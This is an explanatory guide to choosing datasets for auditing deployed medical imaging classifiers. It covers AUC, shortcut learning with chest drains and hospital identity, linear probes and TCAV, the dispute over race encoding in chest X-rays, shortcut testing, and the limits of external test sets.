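# Choosing datasets to audit what deployed medical imaging models have learned

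## What an audit dataset is and why ordinary test scores are not enough

A medical imaging model is a program that takes in a scan or photograph of a patient and returns a finding, such as a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Hospitals use these models to move urgent scans up a radiologist's list, point out suspicious areas on mammograms and measure tumours. In the United States, companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell them. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology. The count does not measure use, since a hospital may never switch on an authorised product, and it can include the same product again after an update.

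An audit dataset is a set of images, not used in training, that an auditor runs through a finished model to find out what it has learned and where it fails. Often the model is already deployed in clinical use, and the auditor cannot see its training data or internal workings. The auditor's choice of images largely determines what the audit can find.

Developers also test their models before sale and usually report good scores. Because of how developers build and test classifiers, those scores measure less than they seem to.

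### Training and scoring a classifier

Most of these models are neural networks. To build one, developers collect images and label each one, for example as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) or "no pneumothorax". For large collections, software often does the labelling. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) used two public chest X-ray collections, CheXpert (224,314 images from 65,240 patients) and NIH-CXR14 (112,120 images from 30,805 patients). Programs produced the labels for both from the radiologists' written reports.

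The network passes the pixel values of an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, using weights that training can adjust. The list that a layer computes for an image is the image's representation at that layer. The last layer boils everything down to one number, the logit *z*, which can take any value, and a fixed formula squeezes the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

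score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. During training, a computer compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference between them, repeating this many thousands of times. This basic procedure doesn't specify which part of the picture the network should use, so the network can learn to use anything that helps predict the label.

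A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, so developers hold some images back for testing. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and position evaluation of chest percutaneous drainage catheter on chest radiographs*, split 1,217 radiographs at random, with 1,094 for training and validation and 123 for the final test. Developers use validation images to pick the best version of the network. Careful developers also keep all images of one patient on the same side of the split.

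The developer sets a threshold that turns a score into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that score at or above the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy images that score below it. For example, qXR-PTX-PE, a product of the Indian company Qure.ai, flags suspected pneumothorax on a radiologist's worklist. According to the FDA's 2023 clearance document, it flagged 190 of 201 X-rays with a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 94.5%, and did not flag 397 of 412 without one, a specificity of 96.4%.

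Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Suppose three diseased images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The diseased image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for qXR-PTX-PE was 0.989.

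*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) points out that the AUC does not depend on how common the disease is in the test set. It still depends on which diseased and healthy images are included.

### The chest-drain example

A pneumothorax occurs when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. It is among the findings that the American College of Radiology advises radiologists to report within minutes, according to *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features*. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that a doctor pushes through the chest wall to let the air out. On an X-ray, the drain is a long, crisp line, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be very faint.

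A classifier could therefore earn a good score by recognising the drain. The drain is then a shortcut, meaning a concept (any nameable property of an image or patient) that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the disease evidence that the developers want the model to use. This shortcut fails the patients who most need help, because those with drains have already been diagnosed. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) notes that an untreated pneumothorax threatens life while a treated one is usually benign, and reports that a classifier had an AUC of 0.94 on cases with drains but only 0.77 on cases without.

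Testing on held-out images from a random split can reveal that a model has memorised its training images, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut is about equally common in the training and test sets. If three quarters of the pneumothorax images in the collection show a drain, about three quarters will show one in each set. Using the drain to predict pneumothorax therefore improves the model's results in testing as well as in training. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that performance can look high while the shortcut is present in both sets, then drop once it is gone.

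Drains and pneumothorax were strongly correlated in the hospital data that Rueckel and colleagues used. Drains appeared in 507 of 677 test images with a one-sided pneumothorax (75%) and in 293 of 2,302 without any pneumothorax (13%), so classifying images only by whether they showed a drain would give 75% sensitivity and 87% specificity. The researchers grouped their images by collapse size and the presence of a drain, then put half of each group in the training set and half in the test set. This divides the groups more evenly than a random split would, but it also makes the correlation almost identical in both sets. The researchers could still study the effect of drains because radiologists had recorded which images showed them and the team scored the groups separately.

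Test images from other hospitals remove correlations found at only one hospital, but the link between drains and pneumothorax is more widespread because it comes from how doctors treat the condition. Qure.ai took its test images from sites that supplied no training data, and some of the images showed medical hardware. However, the FDA document breaks down the pneumothorax AUC by sex and age, not by whether a drain was present. This is not evidence that the product relies on drains to detect pneumothorax, but a reader cannot tell from an AUC of 0.989 whether it does without knowing how many images with and without pneumothorax showed drains.

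### Three purposes of a dataset

People build test collections to estimate a model's average performance, to find groups of patients for whom it fails, or to find out which concepts it has learned. Each purpose needs a different mix of images.

To measure a model's average performance, a test should use images like those the model will process in the clinic, in the same proportions. Even a sound test can mislead readers who rely on the wrong number. In the qXR-PTX-PE pneumothorax test, a third of the images were positive, and 190 of the 205 flags (93%) were correct. In a hospital where 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, only about 35% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

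Averages can also hide poor performance on small groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist sort 643 hip fractures by type to examine a detection model with an AUC of 0.994. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90% for the 38 fractures the radiologist considered subtle. Those 38 made up 6% of the fractures and about a third of the misses. A dataset for finding such failures needs plenty of images from rare groups and a label for each image's group.

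Deciding on the groups is the hard part, and the same researchers tried three ways of doing it:

- An expert can list the subtypes in advance and label them all, which is slow and limited to what the expert thinks of.
- A radiologist can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. The drain problem came to light like this, when pneumothoraces without drains kept turning up among the misses.
- A program can group the test images by their representations and compare error rates between the groups. On NIH-CXR14 this produced a high-error group in which 17% of pneumothorax images had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. On a collection of bone X-rays it barely separated the subtypes at all.

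*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures come from properties of the image signal that are not in any clinical record, so splitting the data by recorded attributes misses them. Grouping images by their representations in the network may also miss these failures, because training encourages the network to discard variation that does not help predict the label.

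To find out which concepts a model has learned, the auditor needs images in which the concept and the disease don't always occur together. For drains, the dataset needs all four combinations: collapse with a drain, collapse without a drain, healthy lung with a drain, and healthy lung without a drain. The second and third are the informative ones, because a drain detector and a collapse detector give opposite answers on them. Ordinary collections have too few images of these two kinds.

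One set rarely does all three jobs. A sample of 1,000 consecutive X-rays from the hospital with 2% prevalence is fair for estimating average performance, but it contains only about 20 pneumothoraces. Perhaps five of those have no drain, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. A set with 250 images of each combination of pneumothorax and drain allows a much sharper comparison between drain and no drain, but its overall score reflects a mix of cases that no real hospital sees. An auditor who knows how common each combination is in the real clinic can weight the group results to recover an average, but only if the images within each group are typical of the clinic.

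A dataset that reveals which groups a model fails on may not show why. If a model misses more lung collapses in images without a chest drain, it may be relying on the drain to detect them, or the collapses without drains may be smaller and harder to see. Size is a poor explanation in the data of Rueckel and colleagues, where 40% of one-sided collapses with drains and 41% of those without measured under one centimetre. They could check this only because radiologists had also recorded size.

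### What the auditor can get from a deployed model

The choice of images also depends on how much access the auditor has to the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access "black-box" when the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, "grey-box" when the auditor also has limited access to the model's internals, and "white-box" when the auditor has full access to them, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data and documentation.

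The most limited form of black-box access gives an auditor only a yes or no for each image. The FDA document describes this kind of output for qXR-PTX-PE, which flags a case on the worklist but puts no marks on the X-ray. With flags alone, an auditor can calculate sensitivity and specificity, overall and for each group, and can count how often the answer flips when an edit removes the drain from an image. The auditor cannot calculate an AUC, because the flags reflect a single threshold, and cannot detect score changes that stay on one side of that threshold. For example, if erasing the drain lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.5, the flag stays on and the auditor cannot tell that the score changed.

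A numerical score shows those changes and lets the auditor calculate an AUC for each group. Scores are usually better compared as logits, because the score scale is compressed at its ends. A drop of one logit takes a score from 0.73 to 0.50 in the middle of the range, but only from 0.993 to 0.982 near the top. A display that rounds to whole percentages loses much of the detail near the ends. The auditor should not read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of disease unless someone has checked that about 80% of cases with that score have the disease. The scores in the study by Rueckel and colleagues were uncalibrated, meaning they had not been adjusted to match real frequencies.

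An auditor can use the representation from one of the layers to train a linear probe, a simple linear model that tries to predict the concept (drain or no drain) from the list of numbers. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, 13 of which can run on representations, given labels for the images. The other seven also need gradients (how the output responds to small changes inside the network), activations from intermediate layers, example images of the concept, or an additional model. Concept activation vectors, which are directions in a representation that separate images with drains from images without, belong to this second group. Deeper access does not guarantee better evidence. Three of the 13 methods reported a shortcut in all the artificial data made without one, and Cajas and colleagues warn that finding a concept in a representation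 does not show that the model uses it.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit should have. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make black-box access the minimum. They argue that an output is unambiguous evidence about the system that produced it, that the same test works on any product whatever its design, and that the developer gives away no trade secrets. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access alone is not enough, because there are far too many possible inputs to cover, results are biased towards whatever the auditor thought to try, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it. The two positions overlap, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access will not always suffice. The objection about inputs matters most for imaging, where it amounts to an objection to badly chosen images. Cen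 and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which evidence has to overturn a starting presumption. If the presumption is that a classifier ignores chest drains, a dataset with only five collapsed lungs without drains will hardly ever overturn it, whatever the classifier does.

Information about a model's training data would help an auditor choose a dataset, because it would show which concepts occurred together in training, but it is scarce for products on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices came without the demographic characteristics of the study population and 91.3% without any assessment of bias. The FDA's database of adverse events reported after sale also has nothing on the size, origin or representativeness of the data behind these products, according to *A general framework for governing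 marketed AI/ML medical devices*. An outside auditor therefore mostly has to guess the likely shortcuts from knowledge of how hospitals treat and image patients.

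## Encoding a concept, relying on it and failing because of it

An auditor who suspects that a pneumothorax model has learned to recognise chest drains could mean any of three things:

- The model encodes drains. From its representation of a new image, someone can predict better than by guessing whether the image shows a drain.
- The model relies on drains. Adding or removing a drain, with the rest of the image held fixed, changes the output.
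- The model fails because of drains. Its reliance on them produces wrong answers for the patients of a particular hospital.

A model can encode a concept without relying on it, and can rely on it without failing because of it, so each claim needs its own evidence. Encoding is a property of a single layer, whereas reliance involves the whole model, from pixels to score. Failure also depends on the threshold applied to that score and on which patients the hospital sees.

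### How the claims come apart

A small invented model shows how. Let *d* be 1 if the lung has collapsed and 0 if not, and let *c* be 1 if the X-ray shows a drain and 0 if not. Suppose the last representation consists of two numbers:

h₁ = d + c  and  h₂ = d − c

If the last layer computes the logit as 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 2, the drain cancels out and the logit is 4d − 2, so the model's output doesn't depend on the drain. The representation still encodes the drain, which can be recovered perfectly because h₁ − h₂ = 2c.

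A second model could have the same representation but different final weights, giving a logit of 2.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 2.5, which equals 2d + 3c − 2.5. A collapsed lung then scores 0.92 with a drain and 0.38 without, and a healthy lung scores 0.62 with a drain and 0.08 without. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags every image with a drain and no others. No test of the representation could distinguish this model from the harmless version, because their representations are identical.

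Even so, the second model may do well. On a ward where 95% of collapsed lungs and 5% of healthy lungs have drains, its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The same model's sensitivity falls to 20% in an emergency department where only 20% of collapsed lungs already have drains.

Reliance can also be too weak to change any classification. With final weights of 2.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −2, the logit is 4d + c − 2. A drain raises every score by 1 but never moves one across the threshold.

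A model that relies on a concept must encode it to some extent, since a chest drain, for example, can affect the score only by changing the numbers that the layers pass along. But a model's failures don't show that it relies on the concept, because the collapsed lungs it misses may be harder to see.

### Linear probes

An auditor who can obtain a model's representations can test for encoding with a linear probe:

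1. Gather images that radiologists have labelled as showing a drain or not, and split them by patient into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Run every image through the finished model, without changing its weights, and save the representation *h* from one layer. In DenseNet-121, a common network design, the last representation contains 1,024 numbers.
3. On the fitting set, find the list of weights *v* and the constant *b* for which the logit v·h + b, turned into a score, comes as close as possible to the drain labels. Here v·h means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding up the results.
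4. Calculate the AUC for drains on the test set.

A probe set is fairly easy to build because its images need drain labels but not disease labels. However, if drains and collapsed lungs nearly always occur together in the set, a probe can falsely indicate that the model encodes drains.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

A concept activation vector (CAV) comes from the same kind of fit. The auditor trains a linear classifier to separate images with drains from comparison images, often chosen at random, and keeps its weights *v*. These weights give a direction, and moving an image's representation in that direction raises the linear classifier's score for drains.

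Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) adds a check on whether the model's output responds to that direction. The auditor takes a set of images from the class of interest, such as collapsed lungs. For each image *x*, software computes the gradient *g(x)*, which lists how fast the pneumothorax logit would rise as each number in the representation rises. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is then

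S(x) = g(x)·v

and the TCAV score is the share of the class images for which S(x) is above zero. If moving towards "drain" would raise the logit in 80 of 100 collapse images, the score is 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation with fresh comparison images and checks the scores against those of directions fitted to random images, which stand for no concept at all. TCAV therefore needs drain images, several sets of random images and images with a known diagnosis, as well as gradients from inside the model.

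The choice of layer can spoil the result. In many networks the last layers only average and add. The network holds a grid of values for each of its channels, averages each grid into one number (pooling) and multiplies the averages by fixed weights (the linear head). With *n* grid positions, and a value a(k,i) for channel *k* at position *i*, the logit is

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/n) Σᵢ a(k,i)

Raising any a(k,i) by one unit changes the logit by wₖ/n, whatever the image. The gradient is therefore the same for every image, and so is S(x). The TCAV score is 1 if S(x) is positive and 0 otherwise.

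Suppose two channels have head weights of 2 and −1. A CAV of (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the score is 1. A slightly different sample of drain images might give a CAV of (0.4, 0.9), and then the result is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and the score is 0. The score depends only on the sign of this one number, so a score of 1 is much weaker evidence than it looks, and the auditor's choice of collapse images doesn't affect it.

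Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with skin cancer models in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. When they ran TCAV with the default settings of Captum, a software library, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Their own version of TCAV found the right concept in 11 of 16 classifiers that they had trained to detect one known concept each. Its concept rankings were also unstable, with an average correlation of 0.32 between networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting point.

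At an earlier layer, followed by nonlinear steps, gradients differ between images and intermediate scores are possible. Even then, the score measures how many images show a response, but not the size of the response. The direction *v* may also point towards features that accompany drains in the auditor's images, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model relies on drains than a change in output when only the drain changes.

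### Race in chest X-rays

The best-known dispute about encoding concerns race. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) on three American chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections.

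The researchers then looked for a simple explanation and found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65 at most. Networks still recognised race after a filter had removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. The result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos across institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, generalised poorly and apparently relied on other patient characteristics.

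These experiments show that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a model trained to detect disease encodes it, because the researchers trained the networks on race itself. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, tested for this with a probe. The team trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, removed its final layer, froze the rest and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for a network trained to recognise individual patients. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* later found demographic information in the frozen representations of eye and skin models as well.

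Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use this ability in ways that lead to different health outcomes across racial groups. Their experiments did not test this claim, and they noted that they had not established any new disparities.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the probe could not support such a conclusion. Using the same patient samples and splits from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, they trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect 14 conditions, then probed four versions of the network for race. The table gives the AUCs on CheXpert for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

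| Training before the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on everyday photographs cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, but a probe can predict race from its representation as accurately as from those of the disease models. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about race. The disease model's AUC of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that disease training taught the network anything about race. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, because a negative result would rule out that the model uses race but a positive result does not show that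 it does.

They also tested in other ways whether the disease model relied on race. When they trained one network on disease, race and sex together, it detected disease about as well as before, which suggests that the race labels added nothing helpful. The joint network recognised race with an average AUC about 0.17 higher than the probe on the disease-only network, which counts against the explanation that the labels didn't help because the disease model already had the race information. The team also plotted the main directions in which the disease model's representations varied and saw no obvious grouping by race, although statistical tests found some differences in the scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They concluded that they had no strong evidence of reliance on race, but that they could have missed weak reliance.

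Their results on failure were mixed too. Among patients in the original CheXpert test set who had a finding, the model wrongly gave "no finding" to 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. After the team resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease frequency, both figures were 20%. For pleural effusion, a gap remained after resampling, with a sensitivity of 72% for Black patients and 78% for White patients. The model's encoding of race was the same in both cases, but the mix of test patients explained only the first gap.

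In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding, use and performance gaps together on 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images. They took frozen representations from six image models that had not been pretrained on MIMIC-CXR and trained a linear classifier for each of ten findings. To measure use, they subtracted the part of each number in the representation that a patient attribute could predict, retrained the classifier and recorded the drop in AUC.

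Sex was the easiest attribute to predict with a probe (AUC 0.942), but removing it lowered the AUC for findings by less than 0.001 on average. Race (Black or White) had a probe AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the AUC for findings by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with a probe AUC of 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop of all 24 attributes, 0.018. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the patient records was the best predictor of the drop, accounting for about half of the variation, and encoding strength added very little.

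The AUC gap between the best and worst of four racial groups averaged 0.069 across nine models. Removing race from the six models tested this way reduced their average gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Part of such a gap is noise from small groups, since the groups' average AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

The method can miss a model's reliance on an attribute, because a retrained classifier can replace the lost information with something correlated. A small drop in performance shows that a classifier can work without the attribute, not that an existing product does. The subtraction also removes only what a linear formula can predict. A small neural network could still predict sex and race from the altered representations, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 respectively.

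### Shortcut testing (ShorT)

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) did this mainly with age in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model's use of it may be justified. They therefore counted age as a shortcut only if its effect made the model less fair without considerably improving performance.

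For pleural effusion in the NIH chest X-ray collection, the test worked as follows:

1. Train a network with two final layers that share one representation, one predicting effusion and the other predicting age.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age layer by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the shared representation to encode age more strongly, a negative factor pushes age out, and zero gives an ordinary effusion model. The team used 25 factors and five random starting points for each, giving 125 models.
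3. Freeze each representation and train a linear probe to predict age. Its average error in years measures the encoding, with a smaller error meaning stronger encoding. A network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, and guessing the average age every time gave 13.6. Ordinary effusion models were at 11.9.
4. Measure how each model's errors vary with age. The team fitted one logistic curve of the model's yes-or-no answers against age for patients with effusion and another for those without, then averaged the absolute slopes. They called the result separation. A value of 0 means no steady trend with age, and 0.01 means that performance changes by roughly 10% per decade of life.
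5. Discard models with an AUC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between probe error and separation across the rest. If models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, the correlation is negative, and the team took this as the sign of a shortcut.

They repeated the test on two altered versions of the data. To make a biased version, they dropped some older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For a balanced version, they dropped images until the ages of the two groups roughly matched. They also tested age in a skin model that recognises acne, and race in a model that detects an enlarged heart on CheXpert images.

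| Task and attribute | Difference in average age | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |
| Enlarged heart and race | not applicable | 0.47 | below 0.001 |

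The race correlation is positive because the team measured the encoding of race by AUC, which is higher when the encoding is stronger. The positive correlation therefore points to a shortcut. In that experiment, some models were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate.

The effusion results also show that how well a model encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to how much its performance varies with age. Among models that encoded age about equally well (probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years), average separation was 0.0016 for those from the balanced data and 0.0384 for those from the biased data. These values correspond to performance changes of 1.6% and 47% per decade of age. An ordinary test score would not have revealed the problem, since the average AUC was slightly higher on the biased data (0.901) than on the original data (0.882).

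In the acne model, age was easy to read and strongly linked to the condition, and the model was considerably less sensitive for older patients. Yet its fairness did not clearly depend on how strongly it encoded age. Brown and colleagues suggest the gap may have other causes, such as too few older patients with acne, a different appearance at that age or poorer labels. But the evidence against a shortcut is not strong. The acne correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, though their p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 cut-off.

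ShorT tests whether a shortcut is present in a training set-up, but doesn't measure how large its effect is. The result can be misleading if the 125 models vary too little in how strongly they encode age, or if some age groups are too small to measure errors reliably.

An outside auditor also cannot run ShorT in full on a closed product, because it requires the training images, the network design and the freedom to retrain the model many times, and a hospital's copy only returns outputs. Running it on substitute models trained on public data would test only those models. The developer could run ShorT before sale and share the results, but an outside auditor can carry out only the fourth step, measuring how errors vary with age.

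### What an audit set must supply for each claim

To show that a model encodes a concept, an auditor needs images with and without the concept, from enough patients to fit a probe on some and test it on others. Both kinds of image should appear among diseased and healthy patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes such a set of 480 chest X-rays, with equal numbers in every subgroup of sex, age and race. Three radiologists also guessed these attributes from the same images, which gave a human baseline. The auditor should also run the images through an untrained network and one trained on everyday photographs, since a probe result means little if probes on those networks do as well. If a product returns only flags, the auditor can't fit a probe with any set of images and can support a claim about encoding only with evidence that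 the model relies on the concept.

To show that a model relies on a concept, an auditor needs images that differ in that concept and as little else as possible. Edited images come closest, provided the edit changes nothing else. Pairs of real X-rays matched on collapse size, patient age and type of X-ray machine are a weaker substitute because they may differ in unrecorded ways. The set should include images with a drain added and images with one removed, for both collapsed and healthy lungs. The auditor needs only the model's outputs for this test, preferably numerical scores.

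To show that a model fails at a particular hospital, an auditor needs real patients, reliable diagnoses and the frequency of each combination of diagnosis and chest drain there. Suppose an audit finds that the model's sensitivity is 95% for collapsed lungs with drains and 70% for those without. If 75% of the hospital's collapsed lungs have drains, overall sensitivity is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 70%, or about 89%. If only 20% have them, it is 75%. These figures show where the model does badly, but attributing the misses to drains requires evidence that the model relies on drains in those same cases. If adding a drain to the missed X-rays makes the model flag them, its reliance on drains helps to explain the misses. If adding a drain changes nothing, the auditor should check the size of the collapses and the accuracy of the labels instead.

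## Representative and external test sets

An auditor who needs images of real patients with reliable diagnoses can often start from a developer's existing test set or compile a new one the same way. Whether such a set exposes a shortcut depends on where the images came from and who labelled them.

### How developers compile a test set

Pathology makes a good worked case because a laboratory does so much to a specimen before a model receives an image. Technicians preserve the tissue, slice it, stain it and scan the glass slide, and every step affects how the picture looks. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, set out the advice of a committee of commercial developers, pathologists and researchers. For an imaginary product that looks for cancer in breast biopsies, the procedure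 would go roughly like this:

1. Define the target population, meaning every image the product may meet in its intended use. The developer writes down which cancers, stains, scanners and patient groups this covers, and how much blur or torn tissue is acceptable. That last boundary is fuzzy, so it helps to keep example images from both sides of it.
2. Collect every case from a fixed period, such as a year, at several laboratories in different countries. The images should come from the point in the workflow where the product would run. If a laboratory rejects blurred slides before that point, they don't belong in the set, but otherwise they do. Collecting new cases to a written protocol is safer than reusing an archive that somebody selected for another purpose.
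3. Fix the reference diagnosis. Several pathologists from different hospitals label the images and try to settle their disagreements, and the developer records any that remain.
4. Record the metadata, such as patient age, laboratory, scanner model, software version and the reasons for excluding any images. These details are hard or impossible to recover later.
5. Keep the test images apart from the development images. A slide scan is so large that developers cut it into small tiles, and a random split of tiles can put pieces of the same slide on both sides. All the tiles from one patient should stay together, and the test images should also come from different clinical sites.

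The advice about sites rests partly on a study of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. According to Homeyer and colleagues, the study found that accuracy estimates were often too optimistic when the same site supplied both development and test images. Standardising stain colours did not stop models from learning which site a slide came from.

The developer checks whether the finished set is representative by comparing it with the target population on each recorded property. Some links between properties are expected, since certain diagnoses become more common with age. Others are warning signs, such as most of the older patients having been imaged on one scanner. To check for unrecorded properties, the developer can cut the tumours out of the images and train a simple model on what remains. If that model predicts the diagnosis better than chance, something in the images other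 than the tumour is correlated with the diagnosis.

Homeyer and colleagues recommend large, varied test sets partly to weaken chance links between the diagnosis and properties like the scanner. Adding laboratories weakens a link that exists at only one of them. But if laboratories everywhere treat suspicious biopsies differently from routine ones, a representative sample will also contain that link, because it is part of the target population. They also concede that developers can usually describe a target population only roughly, which makes it hard to prove that any sample represents it.

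### The argument for external testing

An external test set contains images from a hospital, country or period that supplied no training data. Researchers often treat a good external score as evidence that a model has learned the disease and not a shortcut. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A shortcut raises a model's score only where it is correlated with the disease.
2. The correlations at the training hospitals don't hold at the external hospital.
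3. Nothing else about the new images changes the score much.

If all three are true, a model that relies on a shortcut will score lower at the external hospital, so a model whose score does not drop doesn't rely on one.

A shortcut is useful to a model only where the correlation behind it holds, but that correlation can also hold at other hospitals. Take a model that flags every chest drain as a collapsed lung. With only two possible outputs, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If 75% of collapsed lungs and 13% of healthy ones have drains at the training hospital, the AUC is (0.75 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.81. At an external hospital with similar treatment habits, where the figures are 70% and 10%, the AUC is 0.80, so the test doesn't reveal the shortcut. In an emergency department where they are 20% and 5%, it falls to 0.58. All these images are new to the model, but the AUC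 drops sharply only where the link between drains and collapsed lungs is much weaker.

Other differences between hospitals also affect the score. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a pneumonia model whose AUCs were 5–11% higher on external images than on test images from its own source. The researchers attributed the improvement to the labels, since human readers agreed on more of the external images. A test set of clear-cut cases can therefore hide a drop in performance that harder cases would have shown. Conversely, a model that uses no shortcut can score lower at a hospital whose patients have subtler disease.

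### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

External data did expose a problem when Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested networks for detecting pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

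A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The researchers then built a trivial model that ignored the X-ray and ranked each patient by how common pneumonia was at the hospital. It had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set.

This follows roughly from the overall pneumonia rates. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If one image with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. The trivial model ranks all such pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25 / 2, or 0.86.

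The researchers could have found this without the external images. When they scored the same network on each training hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on. The AUC on the mixed set was inflated because recognising the hospital was enough to rank most pairs of images correctly.

To test that explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

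| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

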